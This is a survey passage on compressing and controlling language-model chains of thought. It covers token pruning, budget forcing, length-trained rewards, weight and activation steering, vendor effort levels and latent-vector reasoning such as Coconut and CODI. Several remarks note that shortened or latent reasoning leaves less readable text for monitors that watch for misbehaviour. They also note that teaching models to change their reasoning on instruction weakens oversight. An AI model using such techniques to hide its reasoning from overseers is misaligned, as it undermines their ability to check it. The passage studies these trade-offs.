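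How much a rewriter can change a chain without lowering accuracy depends on the subject. Lyu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite chains under rules of increasing freedom, asking for half the length each time. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% with the original chains, 76.8% when Gemini could only remove redundant words, and 71.7% when it could fuse steps and keep only the key information. The comparison is slightly unfair to the looser rule, which shortened the output to 51% of the original tokens instead of 68%. Accuracy on general questions barely changed. The most extreme option, replacing the solution with a fixed template, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on mathematics from 67.1% to 49.4% but raised its score on general questions from 35.4% to 43.4%.

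*LightThinker* (2025) lets the model write its reasoning in full but shortens what it keeps in context. After the model writes a paragraph of reasoning, the system appends a few special "gist" tokens, nine for Qwen and seven for Llama, whose hidden states can attend to the question, the earlier gists and the new paragraph. The system then drops the paragraph from the context, and the model continues from the question and the gists alone. Training imposes the same restriction through the attention mask, which determines which positions can attend to which others, so the model has to learn to store in the gists whatever it will need later.

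With a 7B Qwen model trained on long reasoning chains, folding cut the peak number of tokens held in memory by 70% and running time by 26%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 62.8%, compared with 62.9% without folding. The memory saving can matter a great deal, because at 10,000 tokens the cache of a 32B Qwen model takes up about as much space as the model itself.

The gists are vectors, so nobody can read what the model has kept. But they don't increase the opaque depth, because they don't add a new route from the last layer back to the first. A developer can also log each paragraph before the system drops it.

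The larger problem is that a detail missing from the gist cannot be recovered. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LightThinker, replaces the vectors with written summaries and lets the model reopen the original paragraph to retrieve a detail. In one setting, this reduced peak memory by 45% and raised average accuracy by 2.4 points. On long web-research tasks, the context stayed at 30,000 to 40,000 tokens even after 80 rounds, whereas an ordinary agent's reached 100,000 within 60 rounds.

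| Method | What it removes | What it needs | What people can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to be concise | Whatever the model happens to leave out | A prompt | A slightly shorter chain |
| Chain of Draft | All but a few words or an equation per step | A prompt with examples | Terse notes |
| TokenSkip | Low-scoring tokens within each step | A scorer and a few hours of fine-tuning | Telegram-like text |
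| C3oT | Wording and some intermediate working | A stronger model as rewriter, then fine-tuning on both lengths | Short ordinary sentences |
| LightThinker | Finished paragraphs, from memory only | Full fine-tuning with a special attention mask | The whole chain, if the developer logs it |

### Long reasoning chains

Xia and colleagues tested chains of a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write chains of thousands of tokens, which include checks, revisions and restarts. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied TokenSkip to chains from R1, trained Qwen2.5-14B on the shortened chains, and compared TokenSkip with the paper's own method, Conditional Token Selection (CTS).

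| Training ratio | TokenSkip, MATH-500 | TokenSkip, 2024 AIME | CTS, MATH-500 | CTS, 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chains | 90.2% (5,012 tokens) | 40.0% | 90.2% (5,012 tokens) | 40.0% |
| 0.9 | 86.6% (4,941) | 40.0% | 91.6% (4,703) | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 78.2% (6,566) | 16.7% | 86.4% (3,310) | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% (9,824) | 3.3% | 75.6% (2,036) | 10.0% |

Halving the length of the training chains with TokenSkip nearly doubled the length of the model's output. On hard problems, the model repeated phrases until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the scorer, which was trained on meeting transcripts, deleted the words that conclude a line of reasoning. They also found that an ordinary language model used as a scorer could shorten "1/3" to "1/" and delete the variable for a river's speed.

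CTS measures how much easier a token is to predict when the scorer is given the question and the answer. It scores each token as 1/P(token | earlier tokens) − 1/P(token | question, answer, earlier tokens) and keeps those with a large difference. Most of the improvement came from using the answer in this way, and special training for the scorer added a little more. The gain on the AIME at 0.9 is weak evidence because the exam has only 30 problems, so ten points equals three problems.

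Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found little or no loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long chains pruned to half their length with LLMLingua-2. The model scored 27% to 29% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.1% for full chains. They argue that long chains tolerate pruning better because they repeat the essential reasoning in many places. But a model that solves about a quarter of the problems has less accuracy to lose than one that solves 90%, so the result from Yuan and colleagues probably better predicts how pruning would affect a strong reasoning model.

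In both studies, shortening the training data by half didn't halve the output. Lyu and colleagues' models wrote 72% to 81% as many tokens as before. About 30% of the steps in the long chains contained self-corrections, marked by phrases like "wait" or "let me check", but pruning that targeted those steps did no better than pruning that ignored them.

*ChainPrune* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-conciseness" for chains that have fewer tokens but just as many redundant steps. This criticism applies to TokenSkip, which trims words within steps but doesn't reduce the number of steps. ChainPrune samples several solutions, merges steps that mean the same thing, and trains the model to prefer the shorter paths. It cut tokens by 28.1% on five benchmarks with no loss of accuracy. This is less than the headline figures for short chains, but may be a more realistic reduction to expect from a reasoning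 model.

### Judging a shortened chain

Savings should be measured by counting the tokens the model generates in use, since the ratio in the training data or the prompt is a poor substitute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the requested ratios averaged a 30% reduction, but the models' output shrank by only 9% to 21% with their method and 10% to 20% with TokenSkip. The count should include answers that ran to the length limit, because a few answers stuck in loops can cancel the savings on many easy questions.

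Response time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of tokens. Chain of Draft cut output on GSM8K by 79% for both GPT-4o and Claude, but response time fell by 76% for GPT-4o and only 48% for Claude. TokenSkip made Llama-3.1-8B 1.8 times as fast at a compression ratio of 0.5 when a single GPU answered one question at a time. The speedup could differ on a server that processes many requests together. Some methods also need training first. Yuan and colleagues estimate that their scorer, which took 11.4 GPU-hours to train, must be used on about 27,500 questions before it saves that much GPU time.

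Average accuracy can obscure a large drop on the hardest problems. At a ratio of 0.6, CTS lost about a tenth of its score on MATH-500 and more than half of its score on the AIME. A developer should report results by difficulty and include problems that the original model solves only with a long chain. Testing several nearby ratios also helps, since accuracy tends to stay level over a range of ratios and then drop sharply.

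It is harder to measure whether a person can still follow the chain. Xia and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to recover the full version of a compressed chain, and it did so correctly. They take this as evidence that compressed chains remain interpretable. But the prompt also contained the question, so the model could have solved the problem afresh instead of reading the chain. A fluent reconstruction may also hide a mistake in the original.

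A stricter test would be to change one intermediate number in a shortened chain and ask a reader to find the error without seeing the answer. In the pen example, a reader of the good 15-unit chain would notice if 340 became 350, but the bad chain has no intermediate number to check. Even a chain that passes this test may be less useful to an automated monitor looking for signs of misbehaviour, although developers can restore some of that usefulness.

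## Setting how long and how a model reasons

TokenSkip's ratio sets how tersely a model writes, but not how many tokens it uses on a problem. Developers who must limit cost or waiting time need to control that total. They can intervene during generation, train the model to follow a token budget, or adjust the weights or hidden states of an already trained model. If some of the reasoning is latent, something also has to determine when the model switches from text to vectors and how long it stays there.

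### Cutting the chain off or making it continue

Reasoning models write a special marker between their reasoning and their answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this marker for a method they call budget forcing. To stop a model early, the software inserts the marker itself, and the model gives its best answer so far. To make the model reason longer, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it went through the word again and found three.

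The researchers tested the method on s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct they fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Gemini model. They measured control as the share of test runs in which the reasoning stayed within the limit. Budget forcing necessarily scored 100%, because the software cuts off the reasoning at the limit. When the limit was only stated in the prompt, the model stayed within it in two of five runs (40%).

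Adding "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues present a curve in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of this rise comes from cutting reasoning off at a length limit. Lower limits force premature answers on more problems and so reduce accuracy, and raising the limit then looks like a benefit from extra reasoning. Wu found the pattern in four models, including two that were not trained on long chains of thought.

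"Wait" itself did little in Wu's tests. Adding it twice raised the AIME scores of four other models by between 0 and 3.3 percentage points, and 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". With s1-32B, accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because some answers flipped between right and wrong. A developer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop adding "Wait". Varying the added phrase doesn't remove the limit on improvement either. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 paper that rotated through "Wait", "Alternatively" and similar phrases, the best 7-billion-parameter model maintained its performance through six additions but did slightly worse at eight.

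### Training a model to keep to a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length request in the prompt, such as "Think for 1000 tokens." They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Their reward for an answer of n tokens is

reward = C − α × |n_target − n|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. They call the resulting model L1-Exact. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

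reward = C × clip(α × (n_target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. The table gives the rewards for a target of 1,000 tokens, assuming the same α in both formulas.

| Answer | Length | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on target | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, too long | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correct, short | 500 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, on target | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

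Under the exact formula, a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3 but still scores far higher than a wrong answer of the right length. A correct answer scores below zero only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. L1-Max gives a correct, on-target answer half the maximum reward, so the model gets a higher reward by finishing early if its answer is still correct.

The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on length targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. This understates the error, because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Control was weaker on other subjects,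 with an average error of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge.

At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions of L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing applied to the model they started from. Budget forcing often cut that model off in the middle of a step, whereas L1 had learned to fit a complete solution into the space. Against ordinary models that write short chains anyway, L1's advantage was much smaller:

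| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, not a reasoning model | 752 | 41.0% |
| L1-Exact | 758 | 41.2% |
| L1-Max | 720 | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 840 | 45.6% |
| L1-Exact | 859 | 42.2% |
| L1-Max | 816 | 47.8% |

Aggarwal and Welleck emphasise that L1-Max outperformed GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. L1-Exact did no better than the ordinary Qwen model, so being able to finish early on easy problems seems to matter more than the length control itself.

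At least one company has since used the method in a product. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with both rewards, using the exact reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum reward for 100, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A possible drawback is that this training teaches a model to change its reasoning on instruction, and overseers would prefer CoT controllability to stay low.

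### Adjusting the weights or the hidden states

In *CoT-Valve*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on short solutions using LoRA and treated the resulting change in the weights, Δθ, as a direction from long reasoning to short. In use, the weights are θ + αΔθ, where θ are the original weights and α is here a multiplier the developer sets. At α = 0, the model reasons at its original length, and at α = 1 it writes the short chains it learned in training. Values in between give intermediate lengths, and values above 1 can make the chains shorter than any in the training data.

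On GSM8K, QwQ-32B-Preview performed about the same with this method (94.0% with 353 tokens) as with a prompt asking for shorter reasoning (93.6% with 356 tokens). A refined version of the method that also trains on intermediate lengths reached 94.4% with 276 tokens. The main advantage over prompting is the wider range of lengths. The multiplier could reduce the average to 134 tokens, though accuracy fell to 87.5%, while prompting never reduced it below 356.

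CoT-Valve's best-known result is a cut from 741 tokens to 225 on GSM8K, with accuracy falling only from 95.1% to 94.9%. That result came from a variant that retrains the model on progressively shorter chains, so it is weak evidence of how well the multiplier works. With a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the basic method removed 20% of the tokens on GSM8K without reducing accuracy. On the AIME, it removed 40%, but the model solved only 6 of 30 problems, down from 14.

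Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states during generation, without changing the weights. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, computed such a vector by subtracting the average hidden state for easy mathematics questions from the average for hard ones, both taken just before the reasoning began. They then added λr to each hidden state at a given layer, where r is the vector and λ the strength. Negative strengths shortened the reasoning without changing the length of the final answer, and accuracy generally fell. Moderate positive strengths lengthened the reasoning and raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

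Much of the effect seems to come through the marker that ends the reasoning. Negative steering raised this marker's score far more than it changed the scores of random tokens, so the model became more likely to stop. To that extent, steering is a softer form of budget forcing. Negative steering also changed the scores of some words used in reasoning, so the marker probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

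Other researchers derive the vector from chains instead of questions. *VERS* (2026) describes two such methods. ASC adds the average difference between the hidden states of long and short chains, and Manifold Steering removes noise from a direction associated with reflection. *ThinkEdit* (2025) reports that steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in every model tested. Steering towards longer reasoning raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by 10% but brought no reliable gain on a second benchmark.

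Neither λ nor CoT-Valve's multiplier is measured in tokens, so a developer has to try several settings on the intended task and record the length each one produces. A setting that works for school mathematics may shorten the reasoning far too much for competition problems.

### Effort settings

Anthropic has customers choose a named effort level instead of a token budget, and defines effort as a control over how many tokens Claude uses when responding. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has five effort levels, with "high" as the default. Its adaptive thinking, in which the model determines when and how much to reason, is always on. Requests that try to turn thinking off or set a thinking budget in tokens return an error.

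AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the cloud provider's guide to using Claude models, calls the effort level "soft guidance" and describes what each level does on models such as Claude Opus 5.5:

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| low | Keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks |
| medium | Thinks moderately and may skip very simple queries |
| high | Always thinks, deeply on complex tasks |
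| xhigh | Always thinks, at extended depth |
| max | Always thinks, with no constraint on depth |

None of these levels corresponds to a stated number of tokens, so customers can't check whether the model complied the way they can with L1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, a prompting guide for the preceding version, recommends that customers start at "high" and test the other levels on their own tasks, even if they have already done so for Claude Fable 5.

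The guide also lists problems at both ends of the scale. At low effort, the model may answer from memory instead of searching. At the two highest levels, a long task may hit the separate limit on total output. Hitting this limit ends the response, whereas budget forcing prompts the model for a final answer. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic suggested starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens at these levels. The choice of effort also affects how much written reasoning a monitor has to read.

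### When to reason in vectors, and for how long

The simplest rule for latent reasoning is a fixed number of steps, K, chosen by the developer. In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) tried values of K from 5 to 100. Their model starts its reasoning with K latent steps, each moving its input vector by a predicted amount, and then continues in text. An easy problem gets as many latent steps as a hard one, although the text that follows can vary in length.

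*TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets a model switch from words to vectors by choosing a special token as its next token. Other methods switch when the next-token probabilities indicate uncertainty, or use a separate model to trigger the switch. *TYLER* adds three special tokens to the vocabulary, one for each type of latent computation. When the model samples one of them, the system appends several learned query vectors to the context and runs them through the network with an extra set of LoRA weights. A conversion layer specific to that type of computation turns the results into input vectors, which stay in the context while the model continues.

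| Type | Intended role | Where training first places it | Vectors per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global orientation | Planning the solution | Start of the answer | 8 |
| State update | Keeping track of intermediate results | Between reasoning steps | 4 |
| Procedural abstraction | Reusing a solution pattern | Before formulas, code and structured fields | 4 |

Lin and colleagues describe the amount of latent computation as learned, but the number of vectors in each call is fixed, so the model can vary the amount only by making more or fewer calls. All the vectors in a call come from a single pass, so eight vectors provide more parallel computation than four but no more serial depth.

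Training has two stages. The researchers first freeze the original model and insert latent vectors into 15,000 written mathematics solutions at the places in the table, training the new parts to make the rest of the text easier to predict. They then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to make calls. The reward is

R = R_task − 0.1 × s × max(0, n − 5)

where R_task is the reward for the answer, s is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of calls. If a correct answer earns 1, one that took seven calls earns 0.8. A correct answer with one call earns the same as one with five, so the model has no incentive to economise below the budget. Wrong answers carry no penalty for extra calls, which leaves the model free to explore on hard problems.

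With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.6% with an ordinary chain of thought to 65.8%. Most of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 16.2% to 43.4%. The ordinary chain scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experimenters stopped all output at 2,048 tokens and marked any answer without the required formatting as wrong, which probably lowered the score of a model that reasons at length. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 3.2 points.

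The average number of tokens and vectors fell from 1,050 to 628, and response time fell by 18%. A run within the budget uses at most 40 vectors, so nearly all of the sequence is still text.

The evidence that learned timing beats a fixed schedule is weaker than it looks. The learned policy scored 65.8%, compared with an average of 63.4% for making a call at every candidate position and about 62% for calling at random at a quarter to three quarters of them. But the policy's reinforcement learning also changed how the model writes ordinary text, whereas the fixed and random schedules used the model from before that stage. Reinforcement learning with no latent computation reached 62.7%. Without an extra training term focused on the moments when the model makes a call, the learned policy scored only 63.7%. A fairer test would keep the fully trained model and move its calls to random positions.

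The evidence that the types differ is stronger. Swapping the state-update and global-orientation computations in the trained model lowered the average to 60.4%. Removing the state-update type led to more arithmetic errors, and removing global orientation led to more errors in strategy and setup. The model also made more calls on GPQA-Diamond than on GSM8K. Accuracy rose quickly as the budget increased from zero to five calls but hardly rose from five to eight, while responses became noticeably slower.

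A fixed K helps oversight because it sets in advance how much unreadable computation the model will do. TYLER's budget applies only during training, so a developer who wants a guaranteed limit would have to block the special tokens after a set number of calls. Lin and colleagues recommend logging the type and position of each call. Developers of looped models face the same choice between a fixed number of passes and a learned exit.

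### Overthinking, stopping too soon and superficial changes

Reasoning models can write long chains even for a question like "What is 2 + 3?". *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) attributes the excess to redundant computation, unnecessary checking and drawn-out explanations. Sheng and colleagues found that they could predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state before the model generated the first one, with a correlation above 0.8. Their predictor gave higher values for questions altered to provoke overthinking, which suggests that a developer could send such questions to a cheaper model. Steering removed many tokens on the easiest mathematics problems and on general-knowledge questions without lowering accuracy.

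Short chains are often more accurate than long ones, so it is easy to overestimate how much reasoning is unnecessary. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly until a chain fit a token limit, accuracy was higher under stricter limits. They suspect that the model had been on the right track from the start in the short chains, while the long ones included mistakes and backtracking. If so, forcing a long chain to be short wouldn't make it correct. The sampling was also impractical, taking an average of 655 attempts per problem to get under 3,500 tokens.

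How early a chain can be cut off without losing the correct answer depends on how much repetition it contains. Wu found that models that normally write short solutions began to get wrong the problems they had solved when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. By contrast, s1-32B could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its usual output. A tight budget can also remove checking, as in an example from Aggarwal and Welleck. Asked to use 512 tokens on a problem about complex numbers, L1 set it up correctly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right and checked the square root that followed.

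A control can also change how the reasoning looks without much changing what the model does. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited the number of steps instead of tokens, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens in total. In Wu's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 responded to the second "Wait" by repeating its previous response word for word 87% of the time. Phrases such as "let me re-check this" are therefore poor evidence that the model is checking its work. A better test is to give the model a partial solution with a known error and measure how often the extra reasoning corrects it, and also to measure how often extra reasoning makes a correct solution wrong.

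## Replacing written steps with continuous vectors

A model has to learn to reason in vectors before it can switch between vectors and text. This is difficult because nobody knows what the right vector for a reasoning step looks like, so developers can't provide worked solutions in vectors as they can in words. Most methods therefore use written solutions as a guide and remove them during training. Soft tokens avoid the problem by building each vector from words the model already knows.

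### Removing the chain without replacing it

The earliest methods, called implicit chain of thought, removed the written steps without replacing them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) distilled the steps written by a teacher model into the hidden states of a student model that answers directly. The student worked through a problem from one layer to the next, instead of from one word to the next as the teacher did. It could solve some problems that had previously needed a written chain, about as fast as a model that answers immediately.

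In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber introduced a simpler method. They trained a model on full written chains, then gradually deleted tokens from the start of the chain until only the answer was left. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that GPT-2 scored 30.0% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 16.5% after training on answers alone and 42.9% with a written chain.

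Both methods have to fit all the reasoning into the layers of one forward pass, so they add no serial depth. Gradual deletion also worked badly on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 19.0% on GSM8K, compared with 30.9% for training on answers alone. Eight tokens were deleted per epoch, so a slower schedule might have done better.

### How Coconut works

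Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", also removes the written steps one by one, but it puts vectors where the words used to be. In latent mode, the model takes the previous position's final hidden state as its input instead of e(x_t), the embedding of a written token:

input at position t = h_(t−1)

One special token opens latent mode and another closes it. If they sit at positions i and j, the model receives the sequence

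e(x_1), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_(i+1), …, h_(j−2), e(x_j), …

The paper's version runs to h_(j−1), which is one vector too many. The hidden states have already passed through the model's final normalisation layer, which keeps them from growing too large to serve as inputs. The opening marker goes straight after the question. For the closing marker, Hao and colleagues tried using a fixed number of vectors and using a small classifier to determine when to stop. The two methods worked about equally well, so they used the fixed number.

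Training begins with ordinary written chains. At stage k, the developer replaces the first k steps of each chain with k × c vectors, where c is the number of vectors per step. With c = 2, the calculation of the pens in 17 boxes of 24 would go through these stages:

| Stage | Vectors after the question | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408; answer |
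| 1 | 2 | 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408; answer |
| 2 | 4 | 340 + 68 = 408; answer |
| 3 | 6 | Answer |

The training loss counts only the text in the last column, so a vector helps only by making that text easier to predict, whether or not it resembles the step it replaced. At stage 1, for example, storing 340 in the vectors can lower the loss because the calculation uses that number two steps later. The model doesn't sample in latent mode, so the error signal can flow back from the text through every vector.

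### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about made-up categories. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules. In ProsQA, it must decide which of two categories someone belongs to ("Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?"), so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The proof in ProsQA is short, but it is scattered among about 36 statements, many of which don't lead to the answer.

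| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Gradual deletion (Deng, Choi and Shieber) | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens as the replacement | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with no replacement | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
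| Coconut's vectors, without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than the written chain of thought on GSM8K, but took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. Its best-known result is on ProsQA, where it scored almost 20 points higher than the written chain.

The vectors contributed little to Coconut's win on ProsQA. A model trained in the same stages, but with nothing in place of the deleted steps, scored 95.5%, and the older deletion method did slightly better than Coconut. The gain evidently came from removing the written steps gradually. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not have been the bottleneck on the logic puzzles. GSM8K's arithmetic problems provide better evidence for the vectors, because Coconut beat the pause-token version there by ten points.

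The written chain may also have been a weak baseline on ProsQA. The training chains contained only the correct path, so the model wasn't trained to recognize a dead end and go back. It often continued by inventing a rule that wasn't in the question. Training on chains that mention the alternatives and reject them would have made the comparison fairer.

Coconut depends on its training stages, as the last row of the table shows. A model that had all its vectors from the start and learned only from the answer did no better than a model without vectors, and it did far worse on ProntoQA.

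### Searching several branches at once

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result differently. They argue that one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, whereas a written word commits the model to one. A small map of one-way roads illustrates the idea:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → F, H → G

The question is whether a traveller starting at A can reach F or G. A model that writes one place at a time has to choose between B and C. If it writes B, it goes on to D, which is a dead end. A vector can represent both B and C as the sum of their embeddings, so the model can expand both on the next step.

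| Continuous thought | Places in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

After three thoughts, the model compares the vector with the embeddings of F and G. F has a weight of 0.41 and G has a weight of zero, so the model answers F. This procedure is called breadth-first search.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer can do this with only two layers. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

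t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

where u_v is the embedding of node v, V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and |V_c| is their number. The first layer copies the start and end of each road onto a marker token that follows that road in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the roads that start at a place already in the vector, and adds the places where they end. A small network then deletes anything with a very low weight, sets the remaining weights equal and passes the result on as the next thought.

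The theorem covers any directed graph up to a fixed size. One setting of the weights finds the reachable destination in all of them, provided that the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of steps separating any two connected nodes. It makes several other assumptions:

- Exactly one of the two candidate destinations is reachable.
- Every node has its own token, and the embeddings are all perpendicular to one another.
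- The total length of the input, including the thoughts, stays below a fixed limit.

The perpendicular embeddings are the least realistic of these. They require a vector with more numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, but GPT-2's vectors have only 768 numbers for about 50,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues expect nearly perpendicular embeddings to be good enough in practice, and a small space can hold many more of them. But the proof doesn't cover that case, and the overlaps between embeddings would add noise as more of them were combined in one vector.

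The best method known for a fixed-depth transformer with a written chain takes a number of steps proportional to n² on a graph of n nodes. Nobody has proved that a written chain needs that many, so the theorem doesn't establish a strict advantage for vectors. The task also suits parallel search unusually well, because exploring one path never changes another, and the partial results can therefore share a vector without interfering.

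Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions with proofs of three or four steps. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts but scored about 75% with a written chain, and a 12-layer model with a written chain reached only 83%. The continuous thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, although the training chains had shown only the correct path. The model still favored the correct path, and by the fourth step edges on that path received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable edges in general and 0.12 for unreachable ones.

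*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why training produces this pattern, again for a simplified two-layer model. During training, the model learns to match its current position to the roads leading out of it, but the strength of this match stays bounded and never grows large enough for the model to follow only one road.

Hao and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour in GPT-2 when they made it return to text early. In one puzzle, after one thought, the model gave its most likely category a probability of 33%. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to a category that followed from one of the *other* candidates, so it can't simply have continued from its first top choice. However, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found much the same pattern in a model that doesn't feed its hidden states back, so causal tests are needed to determine whether the vectors carry out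 the search.

### Errors that build up

Vectors that blend several possible steps are less suited to exact calculation than to search. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that Coconut's mixed results reflect a general trade-off. They measure a model's commitment by the probability of its most likely next token. High commitment helps with exact calculation but keeps the model from exploring alternatives, and low commitment does the reverse.

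Writing a token removes small errors. If a model's internal result is slightly off but "340" still has the highest score, the model writes exactly 340 and the error disappears. A continuous thought passes the error on. If each step adds random noise with an expected squared size of s, and the network stretches any difference between two states by a factor L, the expected squared error after M steps is

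s × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

With L = 1.1, the error after six steps is about ten times that of a single step, and after 20 steps it is about 211 times. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times the single-step error, however long the chain. The theorem presents the formula as an equality, but L is defined as the most that the network can stretch a difference, so the formula gives an upper limit. The theorem alone doesn't show whether errors in a trained model stay bounded or keep growing.

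The other half of the argument, that written reasoning explores badly, is weaker because its proof assumes that the model is nearly certain at every step. But in the Qwen3-8B entropy experiment, the model was often uncertain at words where its reasoning could change direction. A developer can also sample several chains, which Zou and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

Zou and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that training without a curriculum fails. The vectors a model produces at the start of training look nothing like those in a valid chain of reasoning, so the model has nothing useful to learn from. Coconut's results without its curriculum fit this prediction, but a later method did well without one.

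### CODI

Shen and colleagues suspected that Coconut's staged training limited its performance, because anything the model forgets or fails to learn at one stage carries over into the next. Their method, CODI, trains in a single stage and uses one model as both teacher and student.

As the teacher, the model reads a question and learns to write the chain and the answer. As the student, it reads the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and learns to write the answer. A third part of the training pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". By then the teacher has read the whole chain, so its hidden states at the colon should reflect what the chain contributed. The loss for this part is

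L_KD = (1/M) × Σ |sg[h_teacher] − h_student|, summed over the M layers

where sg means that training treats the teacher's states as fixed, so that the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three parts:

L = α × L_teacher + β × L_student + γ × L_KD

Removing the alignment loss cut GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 24.5%. The researchers also had to delete the last step of every training chain, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it, leaving less of the reasoning in the teacher's hidden states. Keeping that step reduced accuracy to 31.7%. Using a separate teacher, trained in advance, gave 27.1%, or 42.2% when the student also learned to write chains.

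| Method, tested on GSM8K | GPT-2, terse chains | GPT-2, full sentences | Llama-3.2-1B, terse chains | Llama-3.2-1B, full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 44.1% | 34.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| CODI | 43.7% | 35.3% | 55.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 19.1% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

The terse chains were bare equations such as "10÷5=2" and averaged 25 tokens. CODI uses eight positions, six for the thoughts and two for the markers, so its compression ratio is 0.32 against the terse chains and 0.13 against chains written in full sentences. With GPT-2, CODI was 2.7 times as fast as the terse chains and almost six times as fast as the full-sentence chains.

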